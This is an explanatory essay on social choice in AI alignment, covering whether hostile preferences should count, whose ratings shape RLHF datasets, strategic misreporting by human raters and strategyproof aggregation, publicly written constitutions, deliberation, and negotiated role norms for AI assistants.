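A system could count people who wish others harm but ignore their hostile preferences. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, took this view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), where he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that we should satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help them hurt another.

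In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any "external" preference, meaning one about what other people get. If non-swimmers vote for a public pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's interest counts twice, once through the swimmer and again through the admirer, while the interest of someone nobody admires counts only once.

Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether its public-service chatbot should also work in a minority language. This would cost each resident 0.6 in taxes. The ten residents who speak the language would gain 5 each. Another 40 would be pleased for the speakers and gain 0.5 each, while the remaining 50 resent the speakers and would lose 0.5 each.

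| What the town counts | Total | Add the language? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 − 60 + 20 − 25 = −15 | No |
| Everything except hostile preferences | 50 − 60 + 20 = 10 | Yes |
| Only what people get themselves | 50 − 60 = −10 | No |

One argument against Dworkin's rule is that animals and future people often affect decisions only because somebody else cares about them. The rule would ignore a voter's preference for less pollution if the voter held it for the sake of people not yet born. A designer could instead give future people standing of their own, but someone would still have to represent them.

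Leaving out only hostile preferences poses a different problem, because somebody has to identify them. A resident who resents the speakers can say that he is worried about the cost, and his vote looks the same either way. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggested in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that public debate filters out some spiteful preferences, because people find them hard to defend to others. That filter is missing when a rater clicks on one of two chatbot answers, because the rater doesn't have to defend the choice.

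### Who is in the data

In practice, developers decide whose preferences count when they hire raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out that RLHF already gives people weights, which depend on who is in the pool of raters. The table compares HH, an early public dataset from Anthropic, with two datasets designed to include more kinds of people.

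| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the UK and US | 2,215, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

The average HH rater therefore supplied almost 1,500 comparisons.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records conversations between 21 language models and English-speaking adults born in 75 countries, who rated the models' answers. The sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may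 be noise, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. In the US data, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by groups of 100 representative people. When all 100 choosers were white, the population was better off on average than with representative choosers, but non-white people were worse off.

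Varied raters can reveal their different preferences only if the answers they compare also vary. For example, some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model never generates a religious reply, comparisons can't show that anyone prefers it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. In every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and in whether they preferred ones that stressed security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of these preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for four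 answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Because people differed so much within each country, giving each country its own model would still serve many people poorly.

*Algorithmic Impact* used the choices of 2,387 Community Alignment raters to estimate who would gain and lose from different policies. Even the policy with the highest total utility left some raters worse off than they would be with a model that chose at random. A developer can require that nobody's utility fall below a set floor, which in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise be below it. Adding a floor lowered average utility, mainly because protecting a small number of people left everyone else worse off. The estimates rely on comparing scores from Bradley-Terry models, in which someone who answers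 more consistently can appear to care more.

Cleaning the data also affects whose preferences count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters can reverse the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful.

### Raters who misreport

People can also try to gain influence by misreporting their preferences. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, who quickly taught it to be obscene.

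A voting rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule must have a dictator if it always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners, and lets people rank the options in any order.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. To make it concrete, suppose answers differ in depth and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about depth, rater 2 cares only about warmth, and the system picks the answer with the higher total score. Answer A scores 0.5 for each feature, while answer B scores 0.75 for depth and 0 for warmth.

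| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value to rater 1 if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When two answers are equally deep, rater 1 has to choose the colder one to keep up the pretence. The system then picks B, so she gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest rater among many can ruin the result almost completely by claiming to care intensely about something that doesn't matter to anyone else.

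Ruling out misreporting altogether can also lead a system to choose answers with much less total value to the raters. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourite answers, each worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, which is worth nearly 1 to each of them and so almost 10 in total. A system that always follows one rater gives nobody a reason to misreport, but it will pick a favourite worth only about 1 in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total.

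One proposed method leaves raters with little to gain from lying. It estimates each rater's reward function separately and uses the median weight on each feature, adjusted for uncertainty. If three raters put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on warmth, the median is 2 and the average is 3. If the third rater claims 600 instead, the average rises to 201 but the median is still 2. A small incentive to lie remains because the weights are estimates, but it shrinks as each rater supplies more data. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others.

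The drawback is that a median ignores how strong preferences are, even when they are sincere. In the Pell Grant example, the average value of mentioning the grant is 1.2, but the median is −1, so a system that used the median would leave the grant out.

*Algorithmic Impact* is more favourable to standard RLHF. It finds that raters gain nothing by exaggerating if they make no errors and the trained model chooses each answer about as often as they did, instead of always picking the more popular one. A rater can then do no more than vote for the answer they prefer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model chooses at random and the paper's proof allows only certain kinds of preferences. If the system always picks the highest-scoring answer, as in the example with depth and warmth, raters again have an incentive to lie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers a weaker guarantee,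 under which each group does best to report its real favourite but may gain a limited amount by misreporting its other preferences.

### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked the public how AI systems should behave. One way to use the answers is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow a written list of principles. For Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, members of the public wrote the list:

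1. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.
2. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online discussion platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.
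4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
5. The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and trained a model on them.

The scoring in step 4 favours statements that both groups accept. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. If 99% of one group and 70% of the other agree, it scores 0.69 and fails, however large the first group is.

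The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

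*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) supports this kind of participation but describes it as a form of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, so it would not protect a small religious community whose members were spread across both groups.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and mentions new guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and decided which to adopt, deferring some and setting others aside as wrong in principle or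 impractical.

People can also discuss a question before anyone counts their preferences. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues used a language model to mediate discussions in small groups. Members wrote down their opinions on a political question, the model drafted statements the group might accept, and it revised them in response to the members' criticism. The 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their own views often moved closer together. A developer could use the same method to draft rules for a chatbot.

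The developer would then have to choose between people's views before and after the discussion. The case for using the later views is stronger if people learned something, but not if they gave in to the group. Yudkowsky expected deliberation to make people nicer, while Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. An AI mediator's choice of words also affects what people agree to. Recording people's views and reasons before and after the discussion would help show what changed their minds.

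Deliberation also takes time and organisation, which some communities can provide more easily than others. Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that deliberation could therefore worsen existing inequalities. Yet disadvantaged groups may have the most to add. Li cites a 2024 study in which such groups in the US discussed different rules from those of AI developers.

### Agreeing on norms for a role

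Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should stop adding up everyone's preferences. They would have each AI system follow norms for its role that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. They argue that a total can hide what people meant, because a rater who judges one answer more polite isn't necessarily saying that it is better overall. Maximising the total is also computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. People who disagree about politics or religion may still agree that a tax assistant should calculate correctly and not discuss either subject.

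In Li's healthcare example, nurses may focus on the patient as a whole and physicians on diagnosis, so pooling their ratings could produce an assistant that suits neither job. But both professions accept principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm, and each could agree on more specific norms for its own assistant.

The best reply is that nobody can tell what people would agree to without some idea of what they want. One test for choosing between norms is which one gives people the least serious grounds for complaint. If the college chatbot always mentions the Pell Grant, high-income students can complain about an annoyance of 1. If it never does, low-income students can complain about a loss of 10. This test favours mentioning the grant, whereas a majority vote would leave it out. But using the test requires knowing both numbers and comparing them between people.

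A defender of norms can answer that people don't need numbers to see that missing out on money for college is worse than reading an irrelevant sentence. In clear cases like this, reaching agreement takes less information than summing utilities. Agreement is harder when the complaints are similar, as when members of two religions are each offended by what the other wants a chatbot to say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to take part in the negotiation, but someone has to decide who is relevant, and who will speak for animals and people not yet born.
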